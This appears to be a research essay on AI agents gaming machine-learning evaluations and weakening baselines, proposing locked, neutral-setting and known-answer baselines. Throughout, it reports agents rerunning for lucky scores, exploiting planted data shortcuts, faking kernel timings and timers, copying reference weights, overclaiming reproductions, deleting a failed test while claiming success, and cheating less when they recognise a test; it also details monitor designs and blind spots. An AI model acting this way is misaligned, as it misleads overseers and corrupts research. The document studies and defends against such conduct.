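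Selection by test score is hard to detect from a paper alone. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a set of projects, half of which had this fault. With only the papers, it caught 32% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones. With the logs and code as well, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better with the logs.

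### Whether the agents knew

The selection component in Luo and colleagues' study had access to the test scores and favoured high ones, so its behaviour can be explained without a motive. The other cases are harder to interpret because the agents wrote about what they were doing. Their words suggest that an agent can know a change isn't a real improvement without regarding it as cheating.

In the speedrun, Fable reserved the word "genuine" for changes to the algorithm or the GPU code. Just after adding the cooling pause, it planned "one more genuine speedup", which implies that it did not count the pause as one. It was also open about its search for fast machines, mentioning a "long machine-lottery campaign" in the final report with the invented 12-second baseline. But it listed the untimed preparation of images among its main techniques and seems to have considered it legitimate. Fulcrum's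 impression is that Fable knew some of its changes did not make training more efficient, but did not think of them as cheating.

The setup may have encouraged this behaviour. In several runs, Fable finished what it considered the real work and declared the task complete. An automatic message then told it to keep improving its solution, adding that its "best scored solution is what counts". The cooling pause, the 60-round search for machines and the switch to two GPUs all began straight after such messages. If an agent has run out of ideas but still has half its budget and can't stop, it has little left to do except exploit the noise.

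The InnovationEval transcripts show that both agents recognised that reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and did them anyway. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, but leave open how far it reflects intentional cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. They exclude the extra gains from the results whatever the explanation. They quote no passage in which the agents write about hiding the reruns from readers, which would strengthen the case for deliberate concealment.

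Arcadia's agents were the most explicit. The one that submitted near-duplicates said at a check-in that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. But the question had raised the possibility that the competition was changing its behaviour, so the answer may partly echo the question, and the record of submissions is better evidence. Arcadia also acknowledges that its blog task may have invited bad conduct, because asking agents to argue for a fixed conclusion could suggest that misrepresenting evidence was acceptable. When the researchers told the agents to stop resubmitting, this conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, and the agents kept following the original instruction.

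Obedience to the stated goal doesn't explain every case. One programmer had Claude Fable write a program that redraws pictures with polygons, and told it that the real goal was to score well on a hidden test set and that the visible validation score was only a proxy. Fable still used the last 13 of its 20 submissions to try different random seeds against the validation score, which would do little to improve the hidden test score. It may have done this because the prompt also required 20 submissions. Fulcrum suggests a more general cause, that training on automatically checkable rewards teaches models to meet a task's literal requirements rather than its purpose, but it has not tested this.

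## How often agents do this, and whether instructions and monitors stop it

If agents pursue the literal goal they are given, the simplest remedy is an instruction that forbids cheating, and the next simplest is a second model that reads the logs. Researchers have tried both. Almost all of their figures are for reward hacking in general, where the agent inflates its own score, rather than for faults that lower the baseline's score. A rate of 50% in such a study therefore doesn't mean that half of all baselines are weak.

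### Shortcuts planted in the data

BAITBENCH tests an instruction against a temptation that the researchers planted themselves. Besides the task with random labels, Prasad and colleagues built two tasks in which an agent predicts a number from 50 others. In one of them, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here x is the row's 50 features, βᵀx is a weighted sum of them, and bₑ is an offset specific to the entity and unrelated to the features. A model can legitimately learn the weights. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can also recover an entity's offset by averaging its training targets, which reduces the public error almost to the noise level. The hidden test contains only new entities, so the recovered offsets don't help there. In the other task, each row of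 the public test has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer, and the hidden test has none.

A large gap between the public and hidden scores therefore reveals the shortcut. In the runs that AI judges labelled as reward hacking, the median prediction error on these two tasks was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with a median gap of 0.012 in the other runs. The judges could see both scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their labels, but a judge from a model family that had no agent in the study found nearly the same overall rate of reward hacking (59.5% against 57.1%).

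Seven agents each had about 180 runs. In half the runs, the prompt included an extra rule warning against leakage, duplicated rows, overlapping entities and other shortcuts.

| Agent | Reward hacking, plain prompt | Reward hacking, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
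| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Each agent's figure has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. The rule clearly reduced hacking by GPT-5.4, reduced it a little for Claude Sonnet, and made no significant difference for four of the others. DeepSeek hacked more often with the rule than without it. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but the hacking rate barely changed, with 35 of 63 runs hacked without the request and 40 of 71 with it.

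Some of this behaviour isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, because the plain prompt's only instruction was to get the lowest error, and using a customer's past results to predict their next one is good practice if the same customers will come back. The 54.0% rate is harder to excuse because the prompt in that case named the shortcut. The rate also depends heavily on the task, at 82.5% with overlapping entities, 72.5% with near-copies, and 16.3% with random labels.

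In the decomposition of a reported gain, all three shortcuts raise the new method's score through a measurement effect (E₁). None involves a weak baseline, so the baseline shortfall (S) doesn't change. The closest evidence on instructions about baselines is much more limited. Trehan and Chopra's reminders to use the planned settings only partly worked.

### Prohibitions and threats

Explicit rules seem to work better against plainly forbidden acts. In a pilot study, Prasad and colleagues used PostTrainBench, in which an agent has a few hours to train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark. The standard prompt forbids several specific cheats, such as training on the test questions. Agents did not cheat in any of the four runs with this prompt. When the researchers deleted four of the rules, agents cheated in four of five runs, and one scored 99.4% on a set of programming problems.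 The runs differed in length and in the model trained, so this result is only suggestive. Li and colleagues similarly found that agents on long research tasks rarely hacked once the instructions prohibited it.

The contrast with BAITBENCH makes some sense, because training on test questions breaks an obvious rule, while averaging an entity's past targets is a modelling choice that an agent can justify as legitimate. Neglecting a baseline seems more like the second, which is a reason to expect a general rule against cheating to do little to prevent it.

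Telling an agent not to use a specific cheat doesn't always stop it. A software engineer repeated one of METR's tests with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is now several generations old. In the task, which comes from RE-Bench, the agent has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. A solution is valid only if the trained weights end up close to a reference copy, so an agent can pass by copying the reference and skipping the training. An AI judge found reward hacking in all 10 runs. Adding a sentence to tell o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did a long, carefully organised rewrite of the whole prompt.

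Adding one sentence that threatened disqualification for any attempt to cheat did help. o3 hacked in only 3 of 10 runs, and in the other seven it tried plausible ways of speeding up the training. A drop that large would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand, but the engineer tried four wordings and only this one worked. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to hacking. Its reasoning had earlier referred to an autograder and a scoreboard, so the threat may have worked because o3 thought it was in a contest. o3 faked the new running time and left the baseline, the running time of the original program, unchanged.

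### Finding one command among hundreds

A monitor might catch hacks that instructions fail to prevent. Li and colleagues built HackBench (October 2026) to measure how well a language model can find a hack in the complete record of an agent's work. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 produced the records by attempting 13 long machine-learning tasks, five of them from ResearchGym, using only a command line.

Natural hacks were scarce and covered only a few types. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the records for candidates, people audited them, and 41 records with natural hacks went into the benchmark. For more variety, the researchers had GLM-5.2 insert hacking commands into honest records and change any later output the hack would have affected, so that the record stayed consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the results, and people settled their disagreements. This added 128 records with known answers.

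The monitor reads a record of numbered commands and has to return the numbers of those that make up the hack. The median record has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. String matching won't find it, because the same command can be legitimate in one task and a cheat in another. Li and colleagues point to a contest to train small language models quickly, where METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate brittle gains from legitimate ones.

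Two quantities go into the score. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are part of the hack, and recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor flagged. The score combines them:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F₁ of 64.9%, precision of 69.7% and recall of 72.6%. Muse Wonder reached 61.5%, and none of the other six models got above 53%.

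These scores probably understate how often a monitor detects that something is wrong. If a hack is one command and the monitor flags it and three harmless commands next to it, recall is 100%, but precision is 25% and F₁ is 40%. A person who checked those four commands would still find the hack quickly. But every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag a run that has no hack.

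HackBench sorts hacks into eight types, including fabricated results, altered graders, leaked labels and unfavourable results left out of the average, but weak baselines aren't among them. Some kinds of weak baseline would be easy to add, such as a line of code that feeds the baseline placeholder data. Others are harder to detect because no single command is wrong. If an agent tunes its own method forty times and never tunes the baseline, the monitor has to compare how much work went into each.

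### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who reads only the paper has little chance of making that comparison. Luo and colleagues' small auditor caught about twice as many faulty projects when it had the logs and code as well as the paper, but it still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones.

It helps if the agent has written down an expected score beforehand. In the experiments where agents built benchmarks, one agent predicted in its specification that simple solvers would score below 0.6, but they got perfect scores. An AI reviewer with access to the files spotted the contradiction and traced it to notes in the supposedly neutral evidence that gave the answers away. Li and colleagues stress that the score alone couldn't have exposed the leak, because an easy task could also produce perfect scores. The same comparison can also expose a baseline that scores too low, which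 is how Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agent recognised the broken version of Dreamer.

### Monitoring 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a monitored project in which the agents never handled the baseline. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each benchmark gave a gap-closed score, with the untrained model as the baseline and a perfect result as the ceiling. A separate evaluator supplied the untrained model's score and tested every submission, so an agent could not gain by running the baseline badly.

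Monitoring began before any training. Each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the paper before any results came in. One monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially. The evaluator scored only the exact version of the code that had been approved.

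After the runs, another monitor checked every record, including the agents' reasoning. The records were too long to read at once, so the monitor split them into chunks, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat that the agent carried out). A 4 meant a clear attempt to cheat, even if it failed. Each record received the highest rating given to any of its chunks. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to confirm the finding.

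This process identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, it had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to slip a banned plan past the reviewer. (Some cases fall into more than one group.) Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported.

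The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and the same model that powered the agents also confirmed the flags. If the monitors missed half of the attempts, the true rate would be about 5%, which is still low. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. With the baseline out of reach, two-thirds of the remaining cheating was reruns, the same behaviour that Owen and Bye saw in InnovationEval.

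The study's comparison with human researchers is less even. It collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues say that this biases the agents' figure upwards and that they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The study's design weakened the human baseline, rather than anything an agent did, so a monitor that looks for cheating agents would not have flagged it.

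Monitors that rely on an agent's reasoning can also miss cheating that the agent doesn't mention there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models often left the cheating out of their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden string, and no baseline was involved.

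### Lower rates in the newest models

The best argument for leaving the problem to model developers is that the newest models seem to cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

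Other recent models cheated far more often. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The improvement therefore depends on the developer, and users can't assume it just because a model is recent.

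According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counted an agent as cheating if it interfered with the scoring, met a goal by means that defeated its purpose, or overstepped set limits. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. That is serious misconduct, but it has little to do with whether an agent tunes a baseline, so the test can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra produces fair comparisons 99% of the time.

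Rates for the same model also vary widely from test to test. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's runs and 50.0% of BAITBENCH's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark of tempting situations, whereas the two models tied in Gray Swan's test.

The same post suggests that part of the improvement could come from the model recognising that it is being tested. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes someone is checking its conduct, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test may not carry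 over to unsupervised overnight experiments. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

As a control, peralice asked Fable 5.2 to speed up a piece of code, an ordinary programming task whose grader had known flaws. Fable did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its solution to the evaluation set. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, its predecessor had similarly prepared its images before the clock started. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it has improved mainly at avoiding recognisable traps.

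Records of everyday use avoid the problem that agents can recognise tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The rate is low for a single session, but a user who runs many experiments and keeps the best-looking result is more likely to end up with a misrepresented one.

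Closing off shortcuts is an alternative to training or monitoring the agent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with opportunities to skip checks, infer answers from nearby files or tamper with the evaluation. The models exploited these opportunities in between 0% and 13.9% of cases. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning did so substantially more often. Hardening the environment reduced exploit rates without changing the models.

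## Building a baseline that is correct by construction

Hardening the environment can also protect a baseline. A baseline is correct by construction if the way it is built makes it correct, regardless of the agent's care or honesty. Telling an agent to implement the baseline carefully works only if the agent does so. But if the harness runs its own locked copy of a tested baseline, every agent is compared against the same baseline score, however careful it is.

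The phrase "correct by construction" comes from software engineering. Programmers usually write a program first, then test it or try to prove that it works. Dijkstra (1968), in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, proposed deriving the program from its specification instead. In his example, one process puts items into a buffer and another takes them out. The number of items, n, must never fall below 0. Adding an item can't break this rule, and removing one breaks it only when n = 0, so the second process must wait when n = 0. The derivation also shows that no other safeguard is needed.

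*Correct by construction* (2018) reports that the alternative at the time, a method for verifying programs, was hard to use in practice. Anthony Hall and colleagues at Praxis Critical Systems later developed a similarly named engineering method for safety-critical software. Hall's page *Correctness by Construction* reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines of code.

Researchers don't seem to use "correct by construction" for baselines in automated experiments. This section borrows the phrase loosely from programming, because Dijkstra derived a whole program, whereas each construction below rules out only some faults. The practices are better established than this name for them, though benchmarks mostly use them separately.

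One example can run through all of them. Suppose the existing optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and an agent has just invented momentum, which in reality dates from 1964. SGD moves the model's weights θ a small step against the gradient g, the direction in which the error rises fastest:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Momentum keeps a running total v of past gradients and moves along that instead:

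v ← γv + g

θ ← θ − ηv

The new parameter γ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step.

### One code path with a neutral setting

When γ = 0, v is the current gradient, so momentum becomes SGD. This makes 0 the neutral setting, the value of the added parameter at which the new method should behave exactly like the baseline. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) calls this an inclusion relationship. One optimizer includes another if suitable settings let it reproduce the other's steps, exactly or in the limit.

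The agent therefore doesn't need to write two programs. It adds γ to the SGD program, and the baseline and the new method are then the same code with different values of γ. Before any comparison, the harness checks that the edit left plain SGD unchanged:

```
def neutral_test(seeds, tolerance):
    for seed in seeds:
        original = train(frozen_sgd, seed, steps=100)
        edited = train(candidate, seed, steps=100, gamma=0)
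        if largest_gap(original.losses, edited.losses) > tolerance:
            return "reject"
    return "pass"
```

Sharing code between the baseline and the proposed method removes faults that affect only the baseline, such as a data preparation step that the agent included for momentum but forgot for SGD. It also reduces uneven debugging. If the agent fixes a bug in the shared code because momentum scored badly, SGD's score rises too.

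The tolerance has to allow for GPU randomness. In exact arithmetic the two runs would match, since 0 × v + g equals g. But a GPU adds numbers in parallel threads, in an order that can vary between runs, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order, so even two runs of the unedited program with the same seed can differ.

Measuring that difference gives a sensible tolerance. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) set many of the numerical error limits this way in *SOL-ExecBench*, a GPU kernel benchmark from Nvidia. They ran each reference repeatedly on random inputs, found the error allowance it needed, and multiplied that by 1.25. For the optimizer, the evaluator could run the frozen SGD program ten times on one seed. If the losses never differed by more than 0.0004 in the first 100 steps, the tolerance would be 0.0005.

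The short window matters because tiny differences tend to grow during training. After thousands of steps, a correct edit might fail, or a tolerance wide enough to let it pass might also let a bug through. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that avoids most of these differences but is usually slower. A 100-step comparison won't reveal a fault that appears only at the end of training, so the evaluator should also compare final scores over several seeds.

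A correct edit can also fail to reproduce the baseline because it changes the sequence of random numbers. Suppose the new method adds random noise with strength s, so that s = 0 is neutral. If the code still draws the noise and multiplies it by zero, every later random draw changes, and the run uses different data from the baseline run. Giving the new part its own random number generator solves this.

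The test doesn't cover code that runs only when γ is not zero. An agent could write "if γ > 0, train for 10% longer", and the edited program would still match the original exactly at γ = 0. A reviewer has to read that part of the code, which is short if the agent built the method as an addition to the original program.

Some methods also lack a usable neutral setting. Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, approaches momentum only as its constant ε grows very large, and the learning rate has to change to compensate. Swapping one kind of object detector for another, as Claude Opus did with the images of Mars, has no neutral setting at all.

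### A known answer

If the original SGD program is wrong, the edited version will reproduce its faults and still pass a check that compares the two. A known-answer check requires the baseline to reproduce a number from a trusted source outside the project, under that source's conditions, before any comparison counts. If a good paper reports 92% accuracy for SGD on some task and the program reaches 85%, the harness stops before running any comparisons.

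Comparing the baseline's score with the published one can reveal bugs that the neutral-setting test misses. For example, if the line that resets PyTorch's gradients is missing, the "SGD" baseline becomes momentum with γ = 1, so old gradients never decay. The neutral-setting test still passes because the bug is in the shared code, but the score will probably fall far short of the published one.

The accepted range also needs an upper limit, because a baseline that scores too well may have trained on test data. MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training speed, has a similar rule. According to Dell Technologies, a checker compares each submission with a reference program, and a valid submission must take at least as many passes through the data to learn as the reference does.

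*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a benchmark uses a published number as the baseline without requiring the code to reproduce it. Its 48 tasks score an agent by its percentage improvement over the figure printed in a paper. This has the advantage that an agent can't lower the baseline. But the people who screened the code had 15 to 20 minutes per repository, and they confirmed that training started, not that it reached the printed score.

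One of the printed baselines is an accuracy of 76.72%. If the unaltered code reached 78% on the benchmark's machines, an agent could submit it unchanged and be credited with a relative gain of 1.7%. If the code reached only 75%, the agent's first 1.72 points of real improvement would not count.

### How often agents reproduce a published number

An agent working alone would often fail a known-answer check. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents each try to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers set the number to match, the tolerance and a GPU budget in advance. An AI auditor then traced every reported figure back to the run that produced it.

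| What the paper's authors had released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The last row applies to an agent that builds a baseline from a published description. Across all four agents, only 13 of 132 attempts without released code succeeded. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average, so computing power wasn't the obstacle.

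In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. A known-answer check requires that comparison. In another 76 runs, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same machines, so they can't say how many of these misses were due to the agent rather than to seeds and hardware. The papers could also be wrong, and for seven of them, a setting in a released file differed from the one in the paper. A strict check will therefore reject some sound baselines.

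The agents also often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when 10 of its runs had succeeded, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when 27 had. In nine runs, the agent had just repeated a number from the released files.

Evaluators should start from the original authors' code where it exists. The agent used the authors' main program in at least 58 of the 73 successful runs, compared with 160 of the 299 classified failures. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method checked the rebuilt part against a quantity in the paper before starting a full training run.

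Each agent tried each paper at most once, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Stronger models would probably do better, but they may still not be reliable enough to certify their own baselines. In *Into the Unknown*, nine agents, most of them recent frontier models, wrote 135 scientific papers, and 114 failed an integrity check. The most common problems were claims of work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted the records. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers.

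### Evaluator custody

Custody means that the evaluator stores the baseline and runs it, and the agent can't edit it. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks under such an arrangement. An agent proposes an edit, and the framework applies it, with a list declared beforehand of the files open to change. The framework also runs every experiment and shows the agent only the validation scores. After 100 experiments, it runs the best version once on a held-out test and calculates

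improvement = max(0, (agent's score − untouched baseline's score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, so raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 counts as 0.10 after dividing by that range. The range doesn't depend on a trained model, so nobody can inflate the result by training the ceiling model badly, as they can with a gap-closed score.

When the evaluator has custody of the baseline, the agent can't shorten the baseline's training, rerun only the new method, or leave a better baseline result out of the table. Custody also protects against accidents. In one user's account published by O'Reilly, an autoresearch run of 40 experiments had stopped making progress, and the logs showed that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been silently changing a setting in the training file. Locking the file would have prevented this, and a hash, a short fingerprint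 that changes whenever the file does, would have revealed it. The evaluator should also hash the settings files and the data, and record the software library versions.

In the optimizer example, the agent submits its momentum edit as a list of changes. The evaluator applies them to a copy of the SGD program, runs the neutral-setting test against the locked original, then runs the baseline and the edited version on the same machine. The agent doesn't report the baseline score, so it can't misreport it.

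Under this arrangement, an agent that fixes a real bug in its own version of the locked program fails the neutral-setting test, because the two programs no longer match. The agent could pass by applying the fix only when γ is above zero, but the fix would then count as a gain from momentum. It is better for the agent to submit the fix separately, and for the evaluator to confirm it, update the baseline and rerun both programs. The fix then adds nothing to the agent's gain, so an evaluator who wants agents to look for bugs has to reward fixes in some other way.

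When the evaluator controls the baseline, the result also depends on the evaluator's competence. KernelBench supplied its own reference code, but that code was slow because it left TF32 off.

The evaluator may be another agent. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents can rewrite their own prompts and tools but not the component that holds the scorers, the hidden data and the budget. That component keeps its own record of the agents' commands. In three runs without human help, however, an agent also wrote the scorer for its own task. The system tested each scorer on at least four cases with known outcomes, including invalid solutions that the scorer had to reject. A second agent then tried to cheat the scorer, and a third, which never saw the scorer, independently checked the final result. In one of the three runs, the score was reversed, so that worse results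 ranked higher, and none of these checks caught the error. Presumably, a scorer can return the right value in every known case while the system still ranks the values in the wrong order.

### A reference that nobody has to run

For some problems, the reference value comes from mathematics or physics. For example, an agent can't weaken the 50% limit on randomly labelled data by writing bad code.

An optimizer can face a similar test on a function whose minimum is known. Take

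f(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁² + 100x₂²)

which has its minimum at zero. Without random sampling, each SGD step multiplies x₁ by (1 − η) and x₂ by (1 − 100η). The best fixed learning rate is η = 2/101, at which both shrink by a factor of 99/101 per step. Shrinking them to a thousandth of their starting values therefore takes 346 steps, and anyone can work this out without running the baseline.

Momentum with its standard best settings for this function (γ = 81/121 and η = 4/121) takes 58 steps, so it is about six times as fast as SGD at its best learning rate. If the agent had run SGD at half that rate, SGD would have needed 695 steps and momentum would have looked twelve times as fast. The calculation makes it easy to spot the badly chosen setting, and also the missing gradient reset, because with γ = 1 the values swing back and forth forever.

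But nobody has such a formula for training a large neural network. The test shows that the optimizer's code works and that momentum helps on this function. It provides little evidence about the gain on a language model, so the evaluator still has to run a baseline there.

### SOL-ExecBench

GPU kernels are the best-developed case of a computed reference, because the chip's specifications limit how fast any program can run. SOL-ExecBench contains 235 problems that Lin and colleagues took from 124 AI models. For each one they calculated a "speed of light" (SOL), the shortest time in which Nvidia's B200 chip could do the work:

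T_SOL = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / peak memory bandwidth)

A kernel has to do the arithmetic and move the data. At best it does both at once, so its minimum runtime is the time taken by the slower of the two. In one problem, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, the kernel has to move about 126 MB, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the lower bound on the runtime.

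Lin and colleagues turned the bound into a score. If T_k is the new kernel's time and T_b is the time of a baseline kernel, then

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67.

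The formula still contains a baseline that someone has to run. If that baseline took 200 microseconds, the same kernel would score 150 / (25 + 150) = 0.86. The slower baseline inflates this score less than it inflates a plain speedup, which would double from 1.33 to 2.67, and the score can't exceed 1 unless the measurement or the bound is wrong. The simplest way to remove the baseline is to report T_k / T_SOL. For this kernel the ratio is 1.5, meaning it takes 1.5 times the minimum time, regardless of how slow the baseline is.

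Lin and colleagues separate two pieces of code that KernelBench combines: a readable PyTorch reference that defines the correct answers, and a faster kernel meant to serve as the baseline, T_b. They keep the kernels private and can replace them as better ones appear. AI agents wrote these kernels over several rounds, each starting from the best kernel of the previous round, and a person reviews any candidate before it becomes a baseline.

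Measured against the PyTorch reference, the agents' kernels had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the distance between PyTorch and the hardware limit. A kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how close it came to that limit (a correlation of 0.10 on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

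Lin and colleagues also validate their score, S, by showing that it correlates at 0.98 with f, the share of the distance that a kernel closed. This is weaker support than it sounds because, when the PyTorch reference is the baseline, the formula simplifies to S = 1 / (2 − f), so S always rises with f.

The bound did not stop the agents from cheating. The harness rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. These four were the most common:

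| Exploit | Submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision and converting the answer back | 259 | Stricter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the function that measures time | 134 | Checking that function's memory address before and after the run |
| Doing the work in a queue that the timer doesn't track | 100 | Banning extra queues |
| Saving the answer during the correctness check and returning it during timing | 67 | Copying the inputs to new memory addresses before each run |

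In a more elaborate case, the program recorded a sequence of GPU commands for later replay. It did the arithmetic during recording, which satisfied the correctness check, but the harness timed the replays, which did no computation. An AI judge also reads each submission's code before the code runs.

These exploits all falsify T_k, which a computed reference does not protect. The bound does help detect extreme cases. If a kernel appears to finish faster than the hardware allows, either the measurement or the bound is wrong, and Lin and colleagues inspect any such result, but this check misses false times that stay above the bound.

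The bound can be wrong in either direction. It accounts for the inputs' sizes but not their values, so where the answer is always zero, as in three KernelBench tasks, a kernel could legitimately beat the bound by returning zero without doing the computation. A chip that slows down to limit its power use or temperature may also never reach its peak rates, in which case even a perfect kernel would score below 1.

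### What still gets through

The table below applies the four constructions to faults that an agent might introduce or miss when comparing momentum with SGD on a neural network.

| Fault | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The momentum edit also changes plain SGD | Neutral-setting test |
| Neither side resets its gradients | Known-answer check, or the test function with a known minimum |
| The agent shortens SGD's training | Custody |
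| The code trains for longer when γ is above zero | Custody, if the harness also fixes the length of training |
| The learning rate suits momentum but not SGD | Known-answer check, but only if it uses the same settings as the comparison |
| A shared bug costs SGD less than the known-answer tolerance | Nothing |
| SGD is correct, but a better optimizer exists | Nothing |

A small bug shared by the baseline and the new method can still bias the comparison if it hurts one more than the other. For example, if the program fails to shuffle its training data, successive batches can pull the weights in different directions. Momentum averages over several batches, so the bug might hurt it less than SGD, and part of its measured gain would come from that difference. Running the comparison on a second, independently written program would help, since the two programs are unlikely to share every bug.

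Unsuitable settings are harder to notice because sharing one code path makes it natural to use the same values on both sides. With γ = 0.9 and a steady gradient, v grows to ten times g. Momentum at a learning rate of 0.01 then moves the weights as far per step as SGD would at 0.1. If the agent chooses 0.01 because it suits momentum, SGD may take steps a tenth of the right size. The neutral-setting test still passes, because both programs use 0.01 at γ = 0.

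Choi and colleagues found that tuning choices can decide which optimizer does better. Two earlier studies had adjusted little more than each optimizer's learning rate, and one found that Adam did worse than SGD on every task it considered. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the settings separately for each optimizer, Adam never did worse than SGD or momentum. They suggest that the range of settings searched may be the most important factor behind published rankings. Many studies, for example, leave Adam's constant ε at its usual default of 10⁻⁸.

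Using one code path also gives the new method an advantage. Momentum with γ = 0 is SGD, so optimally tuned momentum can't do worse than optimally tuned SGD, as Choi and colleagues point out. On the score used for tuning, a tie or a small win is therefore expected even if momentum is useless, and luck in the choice of γ can make the win look larger. The agent needs the held-out test to determine whether the gain is real.

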